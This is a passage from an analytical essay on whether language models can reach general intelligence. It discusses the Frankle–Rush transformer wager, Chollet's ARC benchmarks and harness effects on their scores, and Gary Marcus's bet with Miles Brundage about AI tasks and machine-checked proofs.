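Dubach names Jamba and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next as hybrids already in commercial use, with three times the throughput. Other models have no ordinary attention. Latent Space (2024) reports that a team working on RWKV, a recurrent design, replaced the attention in a Qwen transformer of 32 billion weights with RWKV's linear-attention layers. Manifest AI's Brumby-14B uses a layer called Power Retention. According to TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman*, this layer trains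 in parallel like attention, needs compute that grows only linearly with context length, like recurrence, and could make training more than ten times faster. It is a relative of linear attention in which the match between query and key is a power of their product, much like the polynomial kernels of the 1990s.

Manifold's users have written several rules for similar bets, and these give different verdicts on the same models:

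| Rule | Attention with mostly Mamba layers | Attention with mostly linear-attention layers | Power Retention only (Brumby-14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has some ordinary attention | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is recognisable as a modified transformer, and close calls count | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens | No | Yes | Probably |
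| State-space models are a new architecture | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |

The first rule is a version of the one Potts suggested. The second comes from Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which counts a model as a non-transformer only if it differs from a transformer as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. The third comes from *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* and the last from *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use*, both also on Manifold.

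The third rule looks the most exact, but under it a hybrid with seven Mamba layers for every attention layer fails while one with seven linear-attention layers passes, even though the two kinds of layer are mathematically almost the same. The second rule is vaguer and probably closer to what most people mean. It also favours Frankle, because a model without attention usually keeps the rest of the transformer. As Interconnects points out, most of the weights and computation in a large transformer are in the feedforward networks, which state-space models either use or leave unchanged.

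Brumby-14B will not decide the wager under any of these rules, because a model with 14 billion weights does not lead on most language tasks. A leading model with a few layers of ordinary attention and many of something else would be harder to judge. Frankle would win that case under the first rule, and I expect a reasonable judge would agree, since a model that still needs attention is poor evidence that models can do without it.

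### Closed models

A judge would also need to know what is inside the leading models, and the companies that own them mostly do not disclose it. Potts remarked in 2022 that very few people knew what Google's PaLM was like. In May 2023 Frankle complained that the big laboratories had become secretive. MosaicML, with about 15 researchers, had become one of the largest open research groups left in industry, which he called a very sad state of affairs. He could only guess how GPT-4 handled images. The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", but that does not show how many of the model's layers use attention.

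Outsiders can look for indirect signs, such as how long a model takes to answer. A model with ordinary attention needs more computation for each new token as the text gets longer, while a recurrent model needs the same amount each time. But engineers can reduce that computation without giving up attention, for example by limiting how far back each token can attend. A slow answer may also just mean that the server is busy.

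The other clue is what companies are likely to risk. One trader on Manifold bet on transformers because they thought a laboratory was unlikely to pay for a very large training run of a new architecture. In February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a lab train a >=1e26 FLOP state space model* put the chance of such a run by the end of that year at 16 percent, though they would have had no way to find out about a secret one.

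In the last months of 2026 the wager is still open, and Frankle will very probably win. No leading laboratory is known to have dropped attention from its best model, and the proposition is that transformers will "continue" to lead, so a judge with no new information would have little reason to rule for Rush. The two men could make the result harder to dispute by agreeing before the deadline whether hybrids count as transformers. They could also ask each laboratory whether its best model contains ordinary attention layers, since a yes or no would reveal very little about its design.

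### The bearing on general intelligence

Frankle's own views show how little the wager has to do with AGI. He bet on the transformer but also makes an insufficiency claim about it, and he sees no conflict between the two. He said on Gradient Dissent that feedforward neural networks, among which he counted transformer models, were fundamentally the wrong technology for humanlike general intelligence. He declined to name a task that would change his mind.

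The wager between Frankle and Rush provides almost no evidence about whether LLMs will reach AGI. Someone who thinks they will might have given Frankle, who bet on transformers, a 97 percent chance of winning. A critic who favors world models might have given him 95 percent, since critics also expect transformers to do best on language benchmarks for now. The likelihood ratio if Frankle wins is therefore about 1.02. A win for Rush would have surprised both of them, but it would not have refuted the claim that LLMs are sufficient for AGI, because a state-space model that learns by predicting text is still a language model and could also be scaled up with more data and computing power.

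The wager is more informative about how easily AI researchers change methods. Rush called it as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. If the transformer is still ahead after nearly ten years, that may be because nobody has found anything better or because chips, software and budgets favour it. Frankle's colleague at MosaicML observed that popular models always run fast on the hardware of their day, because nobody would have developed them otherwise. Rush thought it would be a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest were also the smartest.

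A win for Frankle would fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to train transformers, hybrids and attention-free models on the same data with the same computing budget, at several sizes, and see whether the gaps in performance grow or shrink with size. If a rival did better in these tests and companies still did not adopt it, that would support Rush's explanation. It would also mean that the leading architecture of 2027 was a poor guide to which one could become most capable.

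## The ARC benchmarks and what they were built to show

Frankle and Rush agreed to judge transformers by their scores on language benchmarks. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had argued in 2019 that such scores are a poor guide to intelligence, because developers can raise them by giving a system more knowledge or more practice. He designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, that he hoped nobody could practise for. Language models did very badly on them for five years, then improved so quickly that ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has already released a second and a third version.

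### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes the skill of a finished product, such as a chess program, from the intelligence of the process that produced it. A system that plays well after a hundred games has learned more efficiently than one that needed a hundred million, even if they now play equally well.

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet defines a system's intelligence over a set of tasks as

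$$I=\underset{T}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right]$$

For each task *T*, θ is the level of skill required and ω is how much we value reaching it. *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of that course. *G* is the generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the task goes beyond anything the system and its developers have prepared for. *P* is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and *E* is what it gained from experience. If two systems reach the same skill on an equally unfamiliar task, but one needed a hundred times as much knowledge and experience, the task adds a hundredth as much to that system's score.

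This is a severe standard for LLMs, because anything useful a model learned from the internet counts in the denominator. But nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model. Chollet accepted that fully measuring prior knowledge was impractical, so he proposed rules for a fair test instead. People and machines should face the same tasks with similar prior knowledge, the designers should limit practice to a human amount, and neither the system nor its developers should know the tasks in advance. He also wanted designers to check whether test scores predict success at real-world tasks.

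A score on such a test measures how many tasks a system solved from a few examples, not *I* itself. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the system had little relevant practice beforehand. Much of the later argument is about this condition.

### One puzzle in words

Chollet called his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The first version, now known as ARC-AGI-1, had 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones, with no task repeated. Tasks have 3.3 worked examples on average, each with an input grid and an output grid of coloured squares. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

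Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions one typical rule, which is to remove everything except the largest structure. Suppose the first input has a red shape of two squares at the top and a green shape of six squares at the bottom, and only the green shape is left in the output. The rule could be to keep whatever is green, whatever is lowest or whatever is largest. In the second example, a small green shape at the top disappears and a larger red one at the bottom stays, which rules out colour. In the third, a large blue shape at the top stays and a small red one at the bottom disappears, which rules out position. The test input has a yellow shape of four squares and a grey one of eight. The right answer is a grid with only the grey shape, although grey appeared in none of the examples.

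The test-taker must choose the size of the output grid and fill in every square, and an attempt fails if a single square is wrong. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts. A puzzle like this requires no language or schooling, only ideas such as object and size that people have from an early age.

### What Chollet said about language models

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. In June 2024 he argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that LLMs were a dead end for AGI, although they could still become more powerful and useful (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He complained that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", because LLMs were drawing money away from other approaches.

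The claim that LLMs alone will not reach general intelligence has no date attached, but ARC gave people a way to check one of its consequences. If LLMs mostly reuse what they have memorised, larger ones should keep failing at puzzles they have never seen. They did until late 2024. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024, although models had improved greatly on most other benchmarks in between.

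On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize published its results for o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. Within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, o3 scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private set, which contains tasks that ARC Prize does not publish but must send to a company's servers to test the company's models. With about 172 times as much computation, o3 scored 87.5 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private tasks. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks, so the model had more practice than the two people.

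Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks. But he did not consider it AGI, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. He said we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He predicted that o3 would score under 30 percent on the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95 percent without training.

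### Whether o3 is a language model

Chollet reconciled the result with his earlier view by classifying o3 as a new kind of system. He thought it probably used a neural network to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning. He compared calling such a system an LLM to calling AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, a convolutional network. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, disagreed. He described o1, the model before o3, as an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and o3 as the result of scaling up that training.

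In his 2019 paper, Chollet had already encouraged work on program synthesis, in which a system searches for a program that fits the examples, so his interest in search predated o3. But his account of how o3 worked was a guess, since OpenAI had not published the design.

Krakauer's very small sample weakly suggests that reasoning models differ from their predecessors. In models released after September 2024, a second factor seems to separate benchmarks that reward long searches from those that reward broad recall.

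The answer depends on which part of the paradigm one looks at. o3 is an LLM by the usual definition, which allows for further reinforcement learning. But engineers now expected to improve LLMs through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as bigger text predictors. A critic who had meant that the whole family of systems would not be enough was wrong about ARC-AGI-1. A critic who had meant only that text prediction would not be enough was right, but can no longer use the point against the leading laboratories, because they have all moved on to the newer kind of training.

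### ARC-AGI-2, from 3 percent to 92.5

In March 2025, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the coloured grids but used harder rules. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people with no training can solve the tasks, but it doesn't show how many tasks a typical person would solve.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
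|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | about 3% | not given |
| 2025 contest | Best entry, private set | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro with software by the company Poetiq | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | not given |

The contest and December figures, including the costs, come from ARC Prize. Poetiq's software makes the model check and revise its answers repeatedly, which helps explain the cost.

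Chollet's prediction about o3 came true by a wide margin, though the version OpenAI released was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The prediction was fairly safe, because his own foundation was choosing the tasks. The speed of language models' progress on the second test was more surprising. They took sixteen months to do well on it, compared with about five years for the first.

Aguilera Briones sees ARC-AGI-2 as a sharper version of the same idea, aimed at systems that had beaten the first test with large amounts of computation. But he warns that a test built from one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. A small system from Cognizant, which is not generally intelligent, illustrates this concern. Cognizant trained a transformer with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data, without any general text, in about four hours on one GPU. It solved about 76 percent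 of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17 percent in ARC-AGI-2. The first result is close to the lower of o3's scores, which came from a different set of tasks.

The other system, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network. It searches for short rules and scores 13.33 percent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, the pair scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. So very different methods can earn points on the same test. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a high score, even on ARC-AGI-1, means that a model has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles.

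### ARC-AGI-3 and the game with no instructions

For the third version of the benchmark, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. A player sees a grid, has a few possible actions and gets no instructions. It has to experiment to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. According to the blogger ddxgz, there are 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets.

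The score depends partly on how many actions a player uses. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. A system that tries everything until something works will therefore score poorly even if it wins.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored about 0.5 percent on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 percent, although it scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. As of early October 2026, no model is known to have beaten 62.7 percent with the Standard harness.

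ARC Prize included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed it. It therefore says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, though a typical person may not be able to. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games. Astra may therefore have done better than the average person even on the Standard harness, though its score and this estimate come from different sets of games.

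Human testers cost much less per game than the 99.9 percent run. The run cost $18,817 for fewer than 110 semi-private games (25 of the 135 games are public), or more than $170 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they completed.

### What the harness changes

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but the harness does not preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and also uses compaction, summarising a long conversation so that it can continue.

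In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of its early moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

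TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison on the semi-private games is 62.7 against 7.8 percent. TNW's headline goes too far, however, as the scores at each model's highest reasoning setting show:

| Model and games | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
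|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both the harness and the model affected the scores, but the model had the larger effect. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added 49 points with the first harness and 60 with the second. The games differ between the rows, but Sol did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones, so this mismatch probably makes Astra's lead look smaller than it is.

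Most of Astra's benefit from the adapter probably came from a better record of the game rather than from preserved hidden reasoning. The adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2 to 96.7 percent when ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", a setting that should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve.

It is hard to call this cheating, since a human player also remembers the last move and the reason for it, and the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should manage with it and that it treats all companies alike. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but according to TNW it uses documented features that any developer can call. Rivals have also built their own adapters. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring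 30.2 percent to clearing every level with software from Nvidia, and Strands Agents reports that the same model solved every level once it could search its logs and run scripts.

Other harnesses are a more serious problem because they supply knowledge as well as memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a "Human Intelligence Harness" that ARC Prize made with as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3 percent on the public games in April 2026, when the leading models scored under 1 percent on the semi-private ones. In an experiment by the software company Agno, a small Gemini model scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 after it received notes that GPT-5.6 had written while learning the games. This is what Chollet meant by buying skill, since GPT-5.6 had done the learning for the small model.

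### How people read the Astra result

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people might look back and decide that AGI arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in a statement OpenAI published that Astra was a meaningful step change in both handling unfamiliar environments and how efficiently it learns to do so. But ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and TNW quoted ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop as saying that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking.

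ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world problems. It also admitted that it had been wrong, before the launch, to expect efficiency to "remain a dividing line between humans and AI". It had thought that even a model that won would need far more actions than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average.

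That is the clearest failed prediction in the history of ARC. In March 2026, someone who believed that LLMs cannot learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations would have thought this result very unlikely, and someone who expected steady progress would have thought it more likely. The result is therefore substantial evidence against the first view, at least for situations as tidy as these games. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's original sense, because counting actions measures only the experience a model gains during the game and leaves out what it learned beforehand, which his definition also includes in the denominator.

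### A detector or a moving target

ARC's defenders can argue that ARC-AGI-1 did what Chollet built it to do, because it detected a real weakness in the models of 2020 to 2024 and then detected the change that reduced it. Scores hardly moved for years as text predictors grew larger, then jumped when OpenAI adopted a new kind of training. Scores on most other benchmarks had risen all along and gave no sign of the weakness.

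Sceptics of the benchmark can reply that the target has moved each time a model got close. The role of computational efficiency did change. The 2019 definition concerned how much knowledge and experience a system needs, and Chollet listed computational efficiency only as a possible addition. Cost has since become central. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000 and took this as support for Chollet's framework. But under the 2019 formula, a system that learned a rule from three examples would have counted as highly intelligent even if it used an enormous amount of electricity.

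ARC Prize is considering a larger change next, to tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself. The earlier versions worked because ordinary people could do the tasks within minutes. Few people could produce an important innovation in a test session, so a model's failure to do so would no longer reveal a task that is easy for people but hard for machines.

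Both readings are partly right, because they concern different uses of the scores. The benchmark has been good at showing what current models lack. It cannot settle whether LLMs are sufficient for AGI, because ARC Prize never agreed that any score would count as success. Chollet's criterion of December 2024, that it must be impossible to invent a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, is not much help either, because we can only observe that nobody has invented such a task lately.

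Another check, which Chollet asked for in 2019, is whether scores predict anything outside the test. TNW reports that when Astra came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as Sol on its broad index of benchmarks, although Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3. The firm released a harder index the next day, so the tie may reflect the limits of the old one. Still, the tie is a reason not to treat a 55-point gain on ARC-AGI-3 as an equally large gain in general ability.

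### Finding the cause of a score

Astra's score does not show why the model did so much better than earlier ones. OpenAI may have trained a better text predictor, used more or better reinforcement learning, let the model search longer during the test, or done all of these. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes from its survey that compositional representations and meta-learning are necessary for high performance, because successful systems combine program synthesis with adaptation during the test. A survey cannot establish this, since the successful systems differ from the others in many ways at once. Only an experiment that removes one component can show that the component is necessary.

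To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would compare text predictors of different sizes before any reinforcement learning, using the same harness. The GPT series up to GPT-4o is a rough version of this experiment, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by about 5 points. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, they would test one pretrained model with and without the extra training, as one can with DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They would also have to find out what the model practised on. Anyone can use the public games as a guide to write thousands of similar ones, and if a model had trained on those, a high score would no longer be evidence of efficient learning. A laboratory could train a second copy without any such games and compare the two. Outsiders cannot do this, but they can write games in an entirely different style and see how far the score falls.

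The effect of search is easier to measure, because the tester can keep the model fixed and vary how much it computes. For example, o3 scored about 12 points higher when it used 172 times as much computation, but even the smaller run scored 70 points above GPT-4o. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o therefore did not depend on the extra search, although the smaller run also involved long chains of reasoning.

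Testers can isolate the harness in the same way. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran two harnesses on the 25 public games with the same Gemini model and matched interfaces. OpenAI's experiment changed two settings together. Testing each setting alone would show how much it contributes, though the combined effect may not equal the sum of the two. Memory helps a model more when the model can work out the rules of a game, which may be why Astra gained more points than Sol.

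None of these comparisons would yet show which paradigm deserves the credit. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact symbolic world models and wrote sequences of moves in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Supporters of world models and supporters of neurosymbolic systems could both claim this as their idea. A tester could check whether the shorthand matters by replacing it with an equally informative description in ordinary English and running the game again. If the score fell, that would show that the symbols had contributed to the original score.

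## Gary Marcus's dated predictions and bets

Gary Marcus could take Astra's shorthand as support for his view, because he has argued for combining neural networks with symbols since around 1990. His dissertation was about the past-tense mistakes at the centre of the dispute over rules and networks. He has also made dated predictions and bets based on some of his views, so his record can be checked.

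### What Marcus said scaling would not fix

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in the magazine Nautilus, Marcus argued that deep learning works best where rough answers are good enough, as in finding a photo of a rabbit on a phone. He argued that it does badly with outliers, cases unlike those in its training data, such as when a self-driving Tesla did not recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road.

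In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve in a regular way as their training data grow. Marcus objected to relying on these "scaling laws" for two reasons. The models had improved at predicting words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. The laws were also only observations, so they could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He thought larger models were already making less progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

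Marcus wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol manipulation. By symbol manipulation he means using codes that stand for things and operations that work on any code of the right kind. For example, a program given *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* = 12 can calculate that *x* is 14, and it can do the same for a number unlike any it has processed before. He pointed to a purely symbolic program's win over the best deep-learning entries, by three to one, in a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. He also counted two of DeepMind's successes as hybrids, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold2.

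Marcus does not claim that such hybrids would be enough. He told Communications of the ACM that combining the two kinds of system "might get us part of the way there", and said that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. His claim that scaling is insufficient has no date attached.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI systems would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage would need a 91 percent chance of winning to break even, but each man has promised to donate his own sum whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

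A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide the outcome, with broad discretion. A task counts if a system could have done it by the deadline with modest spending and effort, even if nobody tried. They suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but the rules allow some tailoring to individual tasks. They excluded physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

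| Task | December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Undecidable | No number of films or permitted mistakes |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Close | Models can take in whole novels, but "reliably" has no threshold |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious hallucinations | Undecidable | No agreed measure of quality |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close | Very high scores on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are small |
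| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecidable | No number of briefs or measure of persuasion |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Undecidable | Testing can find bugs but cannot show that none remain |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not done | No known example |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not done | No known example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Undecidable | Major proofs exist, but it is unclear whether they qualify |
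| Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Close | Many successes, but not yet the required 20 out of 20 |

Lenient judges might already pass a system on the first six tasks, while strict judges could fail it on most of them for rare errors, such as inventing one case in a thousand legal briefs.

There is little evidence about the books and screenplays. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of a forecaster's predictions, covers the related task of turning a single paragraph of instructions into a text adventure or visual novel as good as admired human ones. According to the two AI models the forecaster consulted, no system had clearly done this yet.

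The discovery task is harder to judge. On 8 September, according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents under their direction had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether the result is "Nobel-caliber". They would also have to decide whether it shifted a paradigm, and how much direction "little or no human involvement" allows.

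### The proof task and machine-checked mathematics

The best evidence concerns the last task, converting proofs. A system rewrites each proof in a language such as Lean, which requires every definition and step to be explicit, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A shared library, Mathlib, supplies definitions and theorems that mathematicians have already converted. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* reports that an AI agent checked Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about packing spheres, and explains that until recently such work took specialists months or years.

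Larger conversions followed in 2026. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Claude wrote about 13 million lines of code for that theorem, using Mathlib and files that a project at Imperial College London had prepared. Agents from the company AxiomMath converted the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, from some 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*.

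These were prominent projects, while the bet concerns arbitrary proofs. Under a later clarification, a system must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics without failing on any. The papers may depend only on results already in a formal library, or on results that someone could add by reading a limited number of further pages. Marcus and Brundage did not specify that number.

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this test. Its system first maps how the results in a paper depend on each other. One agent translates each statement into Lean, another compares the translation with the original, and a third repairs it if necessary. Other agents then plan and write the proofs, using Lean's error messages to correct them. The system converted 20 papers, and Lean accepted all of them with no steps missing. Two human experts per paper then compared the formal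 statements with the originals. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful and found no discrepancies in 13 of the 20 papers.

Lean could not catch the other 21 items because it checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement means the same as the paper's. In one case, the system assumed key facts that it should have derived. Lean will accept a correct proof even if the system has weakened the theorem by assuming the hard part.

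If success on 13 of 20 papers is typical and each result is independent, a system would convert all 20 papers faithfully about twice in 10,000 attempts. To have an even chance of converting all 20, it would need a success rate of about 97 percent per paper. The 20 papers also came from one field, mathematical optimisation, and Bai and colleagues had first built a library of background results for that field.

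There is plenty of money left for extra checking. The main stages used about 2.2 billion tokens for all 20 papers, which would cost $22,000 even at $10 per million tokens. Experts corrected all 21 items afterwards. This task is almost done if the judges let the ten person-weeks cover such corrections, but still some way from done if the system has to work alone.

In a different field, *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs of the main theorems of seven papers, five from a leading conference on the theory of computing. Only two of the seven papers' proofs needed no axioms beyond Lean's own. The work also exposed a gap in a published proof. No system can faithfully convert a proof that does not work, so one such proof among the 20 papers could make a perfect score impossible, much like the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in Apple's test.

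Other results are less encouraging. *AIProver* (2026) reports that no model proves more than 20 percent of the recent research theorems in the ArXivLean benchmark. But proving theorems is a different task from formalising written proofs. *AIProver* also cites an expert review of Claude's formalisation work, which found that Claude was good at repairing proofs but wrote poor definitions.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but it would not count for the bet, which asks for a conversion of the written proof.

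### Who is likely to win

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. In September 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance that any AI would solve more than four of the ten tasks that year at 28 percent. No forecast from late 2026 is known, and both forecasts came before the 2026 results in mathematics.

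Brundage wins only if AI systems pass at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if they pass the other seven, they must also pass at least one of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Suppose they have a 90 percent chance of passing each of the seven, a 50 percent chance on the discoveries, and a 10 percent chance each on the books and the screenplays. If the chances are independent, Brundage has about a 32 percent chance of winning. These inputs are guesses, and a lenient panel would raise all of them together, but they would have to be much higher to give Brundage the 91 percent chance he needs to break even.

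### What either result would show

A reader who commented on the bet said that the books, screenplays and discoveries demand substantially more than AGI, because few people could produce them. This is correct under the usual definition of AGI, so Brundage could lose the bet even if a system could do nearly everything an ordinary adult can do at a desk.

A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence that LLMs will never reach AGI. Someone who believes they never will might give him a 97 percent chance of winning, and someone who expects them to get there in 2035 might give him 85 percent, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. A win for Brundage would be stronger evidence, because the same two people would have given him 3 and 15 percent, a ratio of 5 in favour of the second person's view.

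The bet can show even less about paradigms than this, because its terms refer only to "AI systems". If a neurosymbolic system did eight of the tasks, Marcus would lose the bet but could reasonably say that his theory was right.

### Who gets credit for a machine-checked proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed, with Claude's help. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released only Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker the next day and declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new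 results*.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result genuinely amazing but denied that Claude had done it alone. He credited Alpöge's months of guidance, as well as Lean and Mathlib, because Lean is a symbolic system. Marcus has made the same argument about systems that add tools and reasoning steps to a neural network. You On AI Field Guide's *Gary Marcus* quotes him saying that some of them "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI".

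Lean fits Marcus's 2022 definition closely, since it applies exact rules to symbols whatever they stand for. It also checks every line of a proof, which a language model cannot do reliably by itself. A model that got 999,999 lines in every million right would write 17 million lines without a mistake about once in 24 million attempts. Without a checker, there would be little reason to believe the proof.

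Defenders of LLMs can reply that a language model that calls a tool is still a language model. The proof checker Lean dates from the early 2010s. It rejects bad steps, but someone or something still has to think of good ones, and for years people had to write almost everything it checked. The main change since then is that language models can write proofs for it.

The division of labour also differs from the one Marcus described. He compared LLMs to fast, reflexive thinking and classical AI to deliberate reasoning. In *Paper2Lean*, the symbolic part checks the proofs. The language models plan them, break them into smaller problems and change the plan when it fails, which looks a lot like deliberation.

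Marcus was right that combining neural networks with symbolic tools would improve results. This is strong evidence against the view that AI could do without symbols, which Marcus attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, who compared symbols to the aether of nineteenth-century physics. It hardly counts against someone who always expected language models to use software, as people do, because that person would also have predicted that a model would do better with a proof checker than without one.

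Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess win, which was impressive but did not generalise to much else. The comparison is only partly fair, because Deep Blue was built for chess and Claude also writes prose and ordinary programs. His point about human guidance is weaker too. Torres, citing Quanta, contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

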